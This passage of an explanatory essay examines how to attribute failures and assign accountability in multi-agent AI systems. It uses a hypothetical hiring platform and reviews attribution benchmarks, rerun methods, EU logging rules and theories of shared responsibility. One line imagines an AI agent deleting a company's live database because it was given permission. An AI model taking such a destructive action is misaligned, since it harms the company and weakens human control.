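| CV screener's output | Her score and the reasons for lost points | The software vendor; the employer, if its assistant stores what it receives |
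| Video module's version and output | The scoring of slow speech, and her score | The third party; the software vendor and the employer see only the score |
| Permissions | The account through which the assistant read both results | The employer and the software vendor |
| Handoffs | When each result left one system and reached the next | Each organisation, for its own end of the connection |
| Assistant's instructions and full input | The prompt and both results, as the model received them | The employer |
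| Model behind the assistant | The exact version that wrote the note | The model's developer |
| Assistant's output | The draft note | The employer |
| Human approval | The recruiter's edits, decision and reasons | The employer |
| Common cause of the two penalties | Her illness | Only the applicant |

Four organisations hold parts of this record. The employer has most of it, but not the parts that explain the scores. Nobody logged the information in the last row, so even an investigator with access to everything else would have to ask her.

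Inputs are easy to leave out of a log, because a record of what each component produced seems complete. From outputs alone, an investigator could see that the assistant described the applicant as having "little energy", but not whether it had received a low score for slow speech or made the description up. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) assigns an error to a step if that step received valid inputs and still produced a wrong output. If the inputs were invalid, the investigator looks further upstream.

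In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the missing inputs matter. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, using software that captured every request to a language model and every reply without changing the agents. They also kept the system's design and each agent's configuration. An AI investigator with the whole record correctly identified the responsible component in 66% of cases and the exact step in 30%. With outputs alone, the figures were 54% and 17%. Removing only the inputs lowered accuracy on steps to 19%, a bigger drop than removing only the design and configuration caused.

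The employer could record its own assistant in the same way, since every request to the model passes through the employer's software. The employer has no such access to the CV screener or the video module.

### First error, decisive error and last chance

Suppose another applicant has never been out of work. The screener misspells his surname, and a later step corrects it. The screener also misreads the start date of his current job as 2023 instead of 2021, which creates a false two-year gap. The assistant repeats the gap in its note. The recruiter's job includes comparing each note with the CV, but he skips the check and rejects the applicant.

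The misspelling was the first error, but it didn't affect the outcome. The misread date was the decisive error, meaning the earliest one whose correction would have changed the outcome. The assistant only passed that error on, and the recruiter skipped the check that was the last chance to stop it.

Researchers disagree about which of these to look for. In the most widely used set of test cases, described below, the task is to find the decisive error. Chen and colleagues count an upstream mistake as recoverable while a later component still has the job of catching it, and assign the failure to the point where that component misses it. An investigator would blame the vendor's screener under the first definition and the employer's recruiter under the second. Each company has a reason to prefer the definition under which the other is at fault, so they should agree on one before anything goes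 wrong. For repairs, they will probably want to know about both the original error and the failure to catch it.

### The Who&When experiment

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) turned failure attribution into a task that researchers could score. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Of the failures, 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and 126 from systems that software assembled. The agents were trying to answer research questions and complete errands on the web.

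Three experts labelled each failure with the responsible agent and the decisive step. A step is decisive if correcting it and letting the run continue from there would have led to success. If several steps qualified, the experts labelled the earliest. They judged this from the logs and did not rerun the systems.

The three expert annotators found the failures hard to label. Each was uncertain about between 15% and 30% of their labels, and they settled those cases through rounds of discussion. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the work, or about 27 minutes of expert time per failure. The dataset's "correct" answers are therefore the annotators' agreed judgments about what would have happened.

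Zhang and colleagues then had language models do the same job in three ways. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops when it flags a step as the error. In binary search, it picks which half of the log contains the error, then repeats the choice within that half.

The all-at-once method had the best average result for naming the agent, at 53.5%, and the step-by-step method had the best for naming the step, at 14.2%. Nugteren cites the two figures together as what state-of-the-art AI achieved, but no single method reached both. A model that sees the whole log can probably judge the agents' roles better, while one that reads step by step focuses more on detail.

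### Results since then

In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report that their method, EMFA, was the best of those they compared at identifying the exact step that caused a failure. EMFA starts from the step where the failure becomes visible and traces back through the earlier steps whose information it relied on, directly or indirectly. A language model then marks where an error entered, where later steps passed it on and where something corrected it. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeated themselves without progress. From these results, EMFA shortlists up to four steps and asks the model whether repairing each one would have saved the run.

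The table gives accuracy in per cent, as Liao and colleagues report it.

| Method | Agent, hand-designed | Step, hand-designed | Agent, automatic | Step, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| All-at-once | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| Step-by-step | 34.3 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

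Across all 184 failures, EMFA identifies the right agent about 69% of the time and the right step about 45% of the time. That is a large improvement in under two years, especially since the original methods did worse than random choice at finding the step in the automatic systems. The differences between the newest methods are less meaningful. EMFA's lead of 3.45 percentage points on steps in the hand-designed system amounts to two failures out of 58.

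Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the results may understate what current models can do. However, three newer open-weight models did worse than GPT-4o with the same method. Training a model for the task can help. *AgenTracer* describes a small specialised model that outperformed much larger general ones by up to 18.18%.

Scoring only exact matches makes the methods look less useful than they are. *DeFA* (2026) reran the old step-by-step method with newer models, which found the exact step in 22% to 27% of cases but came within three steps in about 60%. A developer who starts reading three steps from the error will often find it quickly, but in a composed system those steps may belong to another company.

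Early errors are the hardest to locate. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Magentic-One, accuracy in identifying the exact step that failed was 8% when that step was in the first third of the run and 52% when it was in the last third. An orchestrator that divides a task badly at the start may cause no visible trouble until much later. Orchestrators and planners caused between 18% and 29% of the failures in the three systems.

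Some of the remaining inaccuracy may come from the labels. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every step they thought contributed to a failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code, so they would disagree about where the run went wrong.

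These experts could mark as many steps as they liked, which leaves more room for disagreement than choosing one. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) asked three annotators to identify the critical step and found much closer agreement. They scored 0.91, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, for customer-service runs averaging 29 steps. Agreement fell to 0.67 for programming runs averaging 120 steps.

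The figures from In and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that flawed benchmarks, not weak models, explain the poor results in earlier work. They scored how closely each model's ranking of faulty steps matched the experts' ranking, with 1 for a perfect match. On the hand-designed system, the best single model scored 0.44 and random choice 0.13. The model clearly did better than chance, but its score is low enough that model weakness could still be part of the explanation. Combining models from different developers raised the score to about 0.50, so an investigator should use more than one model.

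Researchers can avoid relying on experts' opinions by planting the errors themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures that researchers made by replaying part of a successful run and then inserting an error. They kept only the cases in which the error made the run fail (*ReCast*, 2026). But planting errors can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one group of these cases, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the inserted error, so choosing the last step that contained reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time, with no understanding of the failure. A high score on such cases is therefore weak evidence that a method would work on real failures.

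### Correcting one step and running it again

An investigator with a working copy of the system can test whether a particular step caused the failure. She corrects that step, leaves everything before it unchanged, reruns the later steps and checks whether the failure disappears. *CausalFlow* (2026) automates this by having a language model propose several corrections for a step, and identifies the step as responsible if at least one of them turns failure into success. When Chen and colleagues let their AI investigator rerun the system, its accuracy in identifying the responsible step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, while its accuracy in identifying the component hardly changed.

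The test can fail when two components are wrong about the same applicant. Suppose the CV screener and the video module each wrongly score a man below their cut-offs, and either score is enough to reject him. If the investigator corrects only one score and reruns his application, he is still rejected because of the other. The test therefore identifies neither component as the cause, although both were wrong.

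The case of the woman whose illness counted twice presents the opposite difficulty. Removing either penalty would have saved her application, so both steps qualify as decisive, and choosing the earliest blames the screener merely because it ran first. The investigator can tell the two cases apart by running all four combinations, as in the employer's test for the double penalty.

| CV score | Video score | Man with two scores below the cut-offs | Woman with two small penalties |
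|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | Uncorrected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Corrected | Uncorrected | Rejected | Goes forward |
| Uncorrected | Corrected | Rejected | Goes forward |
| Corrected | Corrected | Goes forward | Goes forward |

*DCFA* (2026) proposes that when no single correction restores success, the decisive error is the one whose correction reduces the failure most. This works when failure comes in degrees, as in a report with several wrong figures. It doesn't help the man, because correcting any one error leaves his rejection unchanged.

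Another option is to divide responsibility between the errors using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. It adds the errors one at a time in every possible order and averages the difference each one makes. Each error gets half the responsibility in both cases, because the first error added causes the man's rejection, the second causes the woman's, and each error comes first in one of the two orders. These shares don't show that the employer must fix both errors to help the man but only one to help the woman, so the four runs are more useful for deciding what to repair.

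A language model may behave differently on a rerun even if nobody corrects anything, which complicates failure attribution. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses this randomness by repeating a step many times with the same model and inputs, letting the run continue each time, and counting how often the run still fails.

Rerunning a step also reruns everything after it, which can make a harmless step look like the cause of the failure. For example, if only the second of three steps matters and it goes wrong 30% of the time, restarting from either the first or the second step gives a 30% failure rate. Restarting from the third gives 100%, because the bad decision has already been made. Shah therefore picks the latest step where rerunning still makes a measurable difference, which here is the second. This rule finds the last point at which the system could have recovered, so it is closer to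 Chen and colleagues' definition than to Zhang and colleagues'.

Shah tested the method on simulated runs with known causes. In one, failure required two errors together, and the estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45, close to an equal split of the true total of 0.91. The simulations show that the arithmetic works, but not how the method performs in a real deployment. Shah also reasonably excludes tools with real side effects. An agent that wrongly issued a refund would issue another on every rerun unless someone built a test copy of the payment system.

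A rerun that spans several organisations needs all of them to cooperate. The employer can rerun its assistant, but only the vendor can correct the screener's score at its source. The model's developer may have withdrawn the version that wrote the note. A recruiter who has already rejected a candidate cannot read the file again as if for the first time, so the employer would need recruiters who had never seen it.

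### When one decision becomes a chain of delegations

A log designed for a single decision can work well when only one decision is made. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) starts from such a log, which has six parts: the context of the decision, the logic applied, its boundaries (such as thresholds and links to other systems), signs of its quality, any human override and the timing. In one example, a bank's fraud check scores a transaction at 0.72, just below the 0.75 threshold for review. If the transaction turns out to be fraudulent, an investigator can use the record to ask whether the score or the threshold was wrong.

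Suppose the employer now gives its first-round decisions to an orchestrator, which asks one agent to check the applicant's qualifications and another to assess the interview. The interview agent asks a third to transcribe the recording, and the orchestrator combines the answers into a recommendation. The decision is not made at any single moment, which Solozobov calls decision diffusion. A form with one space for inputs and one for logic therefore has nowhere to record the intermediate judgments.

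The evidence is also scattered across agents, each of which keeps its own log in its own format, without a shared reference number. The instructions and working notes that explain an action may disappear when the task ends. The remaining records tend to show that an agent did something, but not why it had authority to do it. If the interview agent marked the applicant down for slow speech, an investigator would need to know whether the orchestrator had asked it to judge delivery or only content.

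Solozobov rates four kinds of system by how many of the six parts they record without extra equipment. Rule-based systems record five, mixtures of rules and machine learning record three, machine learning with human oversight records one, and multi-agent systems record none. The ratings are Solozobov's own judgments, and the paper does not test them on working systems, but the reasons for the multi-agent score are convincing.

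As a remedy, Solozobov proposes a linked set of records. Each agent would record the task it received, the limits of its authority, the checks it made, the work it passed on and the result it returned. A reference number would link each record to the record of the agent that delegated the task. Solozobov does not ask for the model's private reasoning, and warns that a model's account of its own reasons may be invented afterwards. A record that ordinary software blocked a request for an applicant's medical file is much better evidence than an agent's statement that it considered privacy. Solozobov expects that, even with these additions, agents would fill four parts only partly and two not at all.

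A complete record can also be wrong. If the screener misreads a start date, every later log will show the false gap, and nothing in those logs will look unusual. To find the error, somebody has to compare the records with the original CV.

Logs also cannot show how a rejected applicant would have performed in the job, so an investigator of hiring decisions often has no correct outcome to compare with. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, withholding the correct answer lowered the step-level accuracy of failure attribution from 30.3% to 26.1%. Before looking for the cause of a rejection, the investigator also has to establish that it was a failure.

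### Obstacles between organisations

Better logging could prevent most problems with incompatible records. The software vendor might file an application under its own reference number and delete the log after three months, while the employer files it under the candidate's email address and keeps it for a year. The companies could agree to give each request a single reference number that they all use, use the same clock and keep records for the same minimum period. Linked reference numbers are already a well-established way to trace requests through large software systems.

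The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and requires providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If an applicant complains in the eighth month, one company may already have deleted its logs. The Act also doesn't require different companies to keep logs that can be combined.

Trade secrets are a partial obstacle. A vendor can record which version of its screener ran, what it received and what it returned without revealing how the model works. If that record is too sensitive to share, the vendor could keep it and show it only to an independent investigator. But Solozobov points out that an orchestrator's owner cannot force a commercial model supplier to produce such records, so the records may stop at the supplier's interface. Only a contract or a law can change that.

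Improving the records conflicts with privacy because it makes them more sensitive. Anyone who read the companies' combined records could infer the applicant's illness. The companies could keep their records separate, combine them only when someone complains or an authority investigates, and log who reads them. This would limit the harm but not remove the conflict, because any record that can expose the double penalty has to contain the facts behind it.

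Separate reporting channels are a legal problem. Nugteren explains that under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. Suppose a model update makes the employer's assistant harsher towards people with career gaps. The employer, as the assistant's provider, would report what is in its own logs to a national authority. The model's developer would report to the AI Office, if it noticed anything and had a duty to report. Neither report would include the vendor's scoring records. A shared incident number would help officials match the reports, but they would first need the power and the instruction to do so.

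Nugteren uses Zhang and colleagues' results to argue that providers cannot be expected to diagnose such failures alone, since attribution is so difficult even "with full access to logs". But the Who&When logs contained only the agents' outputs, not their inputs. Chen and colleagues judge that developers could not reliably find the cause from these logs in at least 21% of the cases. Providers with complete records should therefore do better than Zhang and colleagues' results suggest. Nugteren's conclusion still holds for failures that involve several companies, because no provider has complete records of those.

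A disability organisation that hears from forty rejected applicants may notice a pattern that does not appear in any one company's logs. According to Nugteren, the draft guidelines on reporting serious incidents give such organisations no way to submit their findings. She recommends creating one for researchers, users and civil society groups. This would also give investigators access to the part of the record that only the rejected applicant holds.

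## Whether one party can be held accountable for the whole

Suppose the rejected applicant complains, and investigators recover every record of her case, including those showing the illness that lowered both her scores. They know what each company contributed, but somebody still has to answer to her for the result. The software vendor can explain the CV score and the third party can explain the video score, but neither can explain the rejection.

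### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in 1980. He argued that many officials contribute to a government's decisions, which makes it hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson preferred to ask whether each official contributed to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses her. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because this can punish people for things they could not have influenced. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because this spares individuals any scrutiny of what they did.

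By that test, everyone involved in the rejection has a partial excuse. The vendor's engineers didn't know about the video score, and the third party's engineers didn't know about the career gap. The staff who built the interview-notes assistant didn't know that one illness could lower both scores. The recruiter read a note that seemed to report two separate weaknesses. But ignorance is a weaker excuse for someone who could have found out, and the employer could have tested the platform with four versions of the same application.

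Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programming errors, weak safety engineering and the manufacturer's poor handling of early reports all contributed. Nissenbaum observed that the person closest to the harm is often not the one who made the important decisions. The recruiter likewise acted last but chose neither the tools nor how they fit together.

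Thompson's officials worked for one government, but in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh examine systems that several companies, linked by flows of data, produce together. Each company may know its direct suppliers and customers but little about anyone further away. Cobbe, Veale and Singh call this limit on what a company can see its "accountability horizon". For example, the third party that scores video interviews may not know that the employer has an assistant, and would then have no reason to ask what the assistant does with the score.

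David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, academia and open-source projects for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). Many of the engineers thought the questions in ethics guidelines were for someone earlier or later in the chain to answer. Modular design encourages this, because its purpose is to let an engineer work on one part without thinking about the rest. An engineer who improves the CV screener can regard the fairness of rejections as the employer's concern, while the employer assumes that the vendor checked for bias.

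Widder and Nafus recommend a "located" accountability, in which people take responsibility for what they can see from their own position and for their dealings with their neighbours in the chain. They don't expect every engineer to oversee the whole chain. On the hiring platform, the screener's engineers could not have been expected to predict this rejection, but they could have told customers that long career gaps often reflect illness. The employer would then have had a reason to check whether anything else in its process penalised illness.

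### A theorem about shared responsibility

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) makes the stronger claim that in some combinations of people and AI agents, no division of responsibility among individuals can be legitimate, however good the records are. Its "accountability horizon" is a mathematical threshold, largely unrelated to Cobbe and colleagues' use of the term.

The model is a network of people and AI agents, with an arrow from one member to another if the first one's output influences what the second does. Each AI agent has four measures of autonomy, but the theorem's threshold depends on only two, both between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy, αˣ, is how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy, αᴱ, is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. The product of the two is the agent's compound autonomy. For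 example, an agent with an executive autonomy of 0.8 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.9 has a compound autonomy of 0.72.

An accountability framework, in this model, gives each member a share of the responsibility for each type of outcome. Tibebu and Shemtaga set four conditions, or axioms, for a legitimate framework:

- **Attributability.** Only members whose actions affect the outcome can have a share.
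- **Foreseeability.** A member's share cannot exceed the probability that the member could have given the outcome in advance, knowing its own action and the information available to it.
- **Non-vacuity.** At least one member must have a share above some minimum, so that responsibility does not dissolve into tiny pieces.
- **Completeness.** The shares must add up to 1, leaving no responsibility unassigned.

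The theorem applies to networks with a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. |C_min| is the number of members in the smallest such loop, and Λ is the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents in loops of this kind. The theorem states that no framework can meet all four conditions if

Λ > 1 − 1/|C_min|.

The proof starts with an outcome that depends only on the members of the smallest loop. Attributability means that nobody outside the loop can have a share of the accountability for it. Each member has to predict what the others will do, including at least one AI agent whose behaviour is partly hidden, so Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude in a lemma that no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. The foreseeability condition limits each share to the same value, so the shares add up to at most |C_min| × (1 − Λ). Completeness requires them to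 add up to 1, which is impossible once Λ passes the threshold.

The hiring platform as described has no loop, since scores go to the assistant, notes go to the recruiter and nothing comes back. Suppose the employer drops the video interview and the vendor starts adjusting the screener in response to recruiters' decisions. The screener then influences the assistant, which influences the recruiter, who influences the screener. With three members in the loop, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If the screener's compound autonomy is 0.81 and the assistant's is 0.72, Λ is 0.72, which is above the threshold. Each member can then have a share of at most 0.28, and all three together at most 0.84, which leaves at least 0.16 unassigned.

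According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, the employer has three options. It could limit the agents' autonomy, leave some responsibility unassigned, or give someone more responsibility than her influence and foresight justify, for instance by naming one human overseer. More audits would help only if they made the agents more predictable to people, which would count as limiting the agents' autonomy.

### What the theorem establishes

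The final arithmetic is sound, but the lemma about foresight cannot be right in general. Suppose an application has only two possible outcomes, rejection or a further interview. The recruiter's probabilities for them must add up to 1, but in the example the lemma would cap each at 0.28, for a total of at most 0.56. The lemma uses how much a member knows about the others to limit how likely the member can think an outcome is. But a recruiter who knows nothing about the software can still correctly expect a rejection if 95% of applicants are rejected. The lemma may hold for finely divided outcomes, such as the exact wording of a note, but the paper does not state that restriction.

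The requirement that nobody outside the loop affects the outcome is also hard to meet. If the employer brings back the video module, its scores enter the loop from outside and influence rejections. The third party could then bear some of the missing 0.16. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that every loop produces at least one outcome that no outsider affects, but they overlook outsiders that feed information into the loop.

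The formula's threshold rises from 0.5 for a loop of two to 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten, so it also oddly implies that responsibility becomes easier to allocate as more members join. Thompson and Nissenbaum worried that it becomes harder. In the model, each new member brings an additional allowance of foresight, but a real newcomer may just assume that someone else is checking. The non-vacuity condition limits this effect only if the minimum share is high enough.

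Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that their simulations check only the model's internal consistency, so the simulations do not settle any of this. They generated 3,000 random networks and found unassigned responsibility in exactly those where the theorem predicted it. This agreement was certain because they calculated the unassigned share as 1 − |C_min| × (1 − Λ), which is positive exactly when Λ exceeds the threshold. Their worked examples also use invented autonomy scores: 0.175 for a clinical system and 0.621 for a group of trading agents, both against a threshold of 0.67.

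A simpler conflict remains even without AI or a feedback loop. Suppose a driver speeds through a town with a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting someone, and she hits someone. The foreseeability condition limits her responsibility to 0.001. If nobody else contributed, the other 0.999 belongs to no one. Almost everybody would reject that result, which suggests that the condition is wrong. The example also undermines the claim that a legitimate framework always exists below the threshold, because the members' combined foresight of a sufficiently rare outcome could be too low.

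Institutions already reject the condition in this form. Courts commonly ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. If so, they can hold the defendant responsible for all of it, even if the chance was small or the victim unusually frail. Employers answer for wrongs their staff commit at work, and ministers sometimes resign over the mistakes of officials they have never met. Under strict liability, a party may have to pay even if it took every reasonable care. Institutions relax completeness too, since some accidents are nobody's fault, and under joint liability each of several parties can be held responsible for the whole loss.

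As an alternative, Tibebu and Shemtaga propose assigning responsibility to groups as well as individuals. In the example, the unassigned 0.16 could belong jointly to the loop's three members. They mention the Shapley value as one possible tool but leave the method to a later paper. They note that the impossibility disappears if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, a view they associate with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics.

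Shared accountability on the hiring platform would need more than a numerical share for each party. An AI screener cannot apologise or pay, so its share would have to pass to the vendor. Whether or not the theorem is correct, it would be worth the employer and the vendor agreeing in advance to investigate jointly any complaint that involves both their products, and how to divide the cost of correcting it.

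### Naming one owner

Organisations usually prefer the simpler solution of naming someone. Tibebu and Shemtaga describe Singapore's 2026 governance framework for agentic AI as the first dedicated to such systems. They summarise its four recommendations as bounding risks through design, making humans meaningfully accountable, implementing technical controls and enabling end users to take responsibility. The word "meaningfully" matters because an organisation can easily name someone as accountable without giving that person any power.

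A panel that MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group convened in September 2026 came to a similar view. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), 72% of the 29 experts who responded agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision-makers. The organisers' article recommended naming a human accountable for every decision. It also recommended governing the whole system, including its developers and the company that deploys it, so that responsibility "has somewhere real to land but remains shared". SmarterArticles sees a tension between these recommendations, because naming a person is much easier than setting up a working arrangement among several companies.

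There are good reasons to name an owner. People are responsible by default for what they approve, but AI agents are not. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, observes that a colleague who signs off a change can be questioned and sanctioned, whereas an agent's "approval" makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has decided who is. On the hiring platform, an agent might approve a new version of the screener after running some tests. If the tests missed a problem, the employer would find that no person had accepted the risk.

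Accountability may also make people more careful. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) describes research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among users of clinical decision-support software. People with moderate knowledge of AI relied on the software more than novices or experts did. Making participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias. This supports holding a recruiter accountable for checking notes, but it gives weaker support for holding her accountable for a screener she can't inspect.

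McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* makes the person or team using agents accountable for outputs and oversight, and whoever builds, trains or orchestrates the workflow accountable for accuracy and safeguards. This works well when each fault clearly belongs to one side, but the double penalty is hard to assign to either. The vendor could say that its score was accurate, and the employer's recruiters could say that they had no reason to doubt it, so someone also has to be accountable for the combined system.

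Executable Company's newsletter article *Responsibility Before Automation* suggests asking what the named person can see, what she can change and what happens when she says no. The table applies those questions to four parties that might be held accountable for the hiring platform. Its entries are inferences from how the platform works.

| Possible owner | What they can see | What they can change | What they can stop |
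|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | The note, and perhaps both scores | The decision on one applicant | That applicant's rejection |
| Employer's head of recruitment | Notes, scores and decisions for all applicants | The assistant's instructions and any settings the vendor offers | The use of any tool, if senior managers agree |
| Vendor's product manager | CV scores and the connections between tools | The screener and the rules for joining the platform | The video module's connection to the platform |
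| Third party's product manager | Video scores | How the video module treats slow speech | The module itself |

The head of recruitment is the best person to hold accountable for the combined result. She can compare applicants across the whole process, change how the assistant uses the scores and withdraw a tool. She cannot rewrite the screener, so the employer would need contracts that let her demand evidence from the suppliers and refuse updates. Without those contracts, her accountability would mainly mean that she received the complaints.

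Naming her would also not mean claiming that she caused the rejection. She could explain it to the applicant, order a correction and then take the matter up with the vendor and the third party. She can be the person who must answer for the rejection even if others did more of the harm, but colleagues and journalists may not make that distinction after a failure.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators, but they had been misled by a control-room light, which showed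 only that a valve had received the signal to close, when in fact the valve had stuck open.

Accountability is harder to judge in a more recent case, the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, says nobody could name a single culprit and lists the safety driver, the engineers, Uber's leadership and the regulators as candidates. The criminal law, however, did in effect settle on the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 after prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable.

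US safety investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone and considered her inattention the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Holding the driver responsible for her inattention is reasonable, but it does not account for Uber's decisions, which made such inattention more likely and more dangerous.

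Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, found a less obvious form of the problem in ordinary workplaces. They interviewed 16 US workers (six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management) for about 90 minutes each. All had used a decision-support system regularly for at least three months. The researchers coded the transcripts and compared who made each decision, who could contest it and who had to explain it.

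Doctors mostly kept the final decision, and the software assisted them. In finance, software approved or refused loans and bank staff explained the result to customers. Lee and colleagues call these staff "explainers-of-record". One banker said of refused customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another recalled the software approving one customer and refusing a very similar one, to whom the banker could only apologize. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers still answer for decisions that the software has largely taken over.

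Some of the loan refusals resemble the applicant's case. Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed medical problems or natural disasters. They thought the software had missed important circumstances, but it gave them few ways to add the information or change the result. They then had to defend refusals they considered mistaken.

The third group is even closer to the hiring platform because it included a director of recruitment. His software only made recommendations, which people could formally overrule. In practice, his team started from the recommendation and usually followed it. "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team," he said. An employer could therefore describe its recruiters as the final decision-makers while making it much easier for them to agree with the software than to disagree.

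Lee and colleagues acknowledge that 16 interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Almost all the interviewees in each role also came from one line of work, so some differences between roles may reflect banking or medicine more than the position of the software. The researchers did not speak to customers or to the managers who bought the systems. SmarterArticles reports that a field study by Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, covering banking, recruitment and biotechnology, also found that employers expected workers to defend AI decisions they had not made.

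The interviews suggest several changes to the hiring platform. The recruiter should see both scores and the reasons for them, in terms she could repeat to an applicant. She should be able to record that an illness explains a career gap, and the record should affect the result. For at least a sample of cases, she should have to justify agreeing with the assistant as fully as disagreeing with it. Workers in the third group also wanted to question patterns over time, so recruiters should be able to report that the platform seems to reject people who have been ill. If the employer cannot make these changes, it should not present the recruiter as the person accountable for the rejection.

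### Treating the whole as a group agent

If no individual has enough control, the system itself might be the accountable party. In a conversation published in *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), the philosopher Christian List, who helped develop the theory of group agency, argues that some collectives, such as companies and states, are agents in their own right. To qualify, a collective must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to act on the environment in pursuit of those goals. A crowd moving through a square is not an agent by this standard, even though it behaves in ways that no individual intended.

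Companies show why this might be useful. When a company causes harm, a court may be unable to hold any employee, manager or director liable, but it can still hold the company liable and make it pay. List sees corporate liability as a template for thinking about AI, though he does not claim that everything carries over. He also points out that a group of AI agents would be hard to punish because, unlike a company, it may have no assets for a court to take.

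The software company's orchestrator and its fifty sub-agents could plausibly meet List's conditions. Together they keep a record of the task, pursue a goal and use tools to reach it. But the company already owns and controls them all, has assets and can appear in court. Treating the agents as a separate accountable party would add little and could harm claimants if the company used the agents' supposed independence to avoid paying.

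The hiring platform is a poor candidate for group agency. The employer wants suitable recruits, while the suppliers want to sell their products to many employers. No component represents the whole recruitment process, and nothing in the platform pursues a goal that all the owners share. The more independent the owners of a system of systems are, the less likely it is to be a group agent. Group agency therefore fits systems that already have a single owner to hold accountable better than those where such an owner is hard to find.

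The employer, the vendor and the third party could deliberately create a group agent by setting up a joint body that reviews complaints, can suspend any tool and holds money to compensate applicants. This body would have the goals and information that the platform lacks. It would be excessive for one employer, but it might be practical for a vendor that serves hundreds. Thompson's objection to collective blame would still apply, so the body should also identify which people made poor decisions. Otherwise the companies could treat compensation as a routine cost and leave the screener unchanged.

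### Whether responsibility gaps are real

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that when a machine learns from experience, its makers and operators may be unable to predict or control what it does, so nobody can fairly bear responsibility for the result. Peter Königs argued in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022) that those who believe in such gaps have not explained clearly when they occur or why they would matter. Tibebu and Shemtaga place him among the "deflationists", who think that existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty.

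*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that many gaps are real, although it considers the lack of accountability serious. Engineers call a system autonomous when it works without step-by-step instructions, while Kantian philosophers use the word for a being that can choose its own moral principles. Confusing these meanings makes "the system acted autonomously" sound like a complete explanation, even though people chose the system's goals, training and permissions. If an agent deletes a company's live database, for example, somebody gave it permission to do so.

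The double penalty also came from human choices. The suppliers sold tools with those penalties, and the employer combined the scores without testing the result. The machines' owners could have discovered everything the machines did. Medsker and Virmani would still say that causation was distributed, since no single actor controlled every step. But people can be partly to blame even when no one person is fully to blame.

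A real gap is more plausible if the vendor, the third party and the employer had all tested carefully and shared their results, but still missed a penalty that appeared only in rare combinations. Nobody would then deserve much blame. Königs's second challenge would matter here, because the applicant might mainly want an explanation, a fresh review and compensation, and the employer could provide all three without finding a culprit. Insisting on finding a culprit could even do harm, since the recruiter would be the easiest person to accuse.

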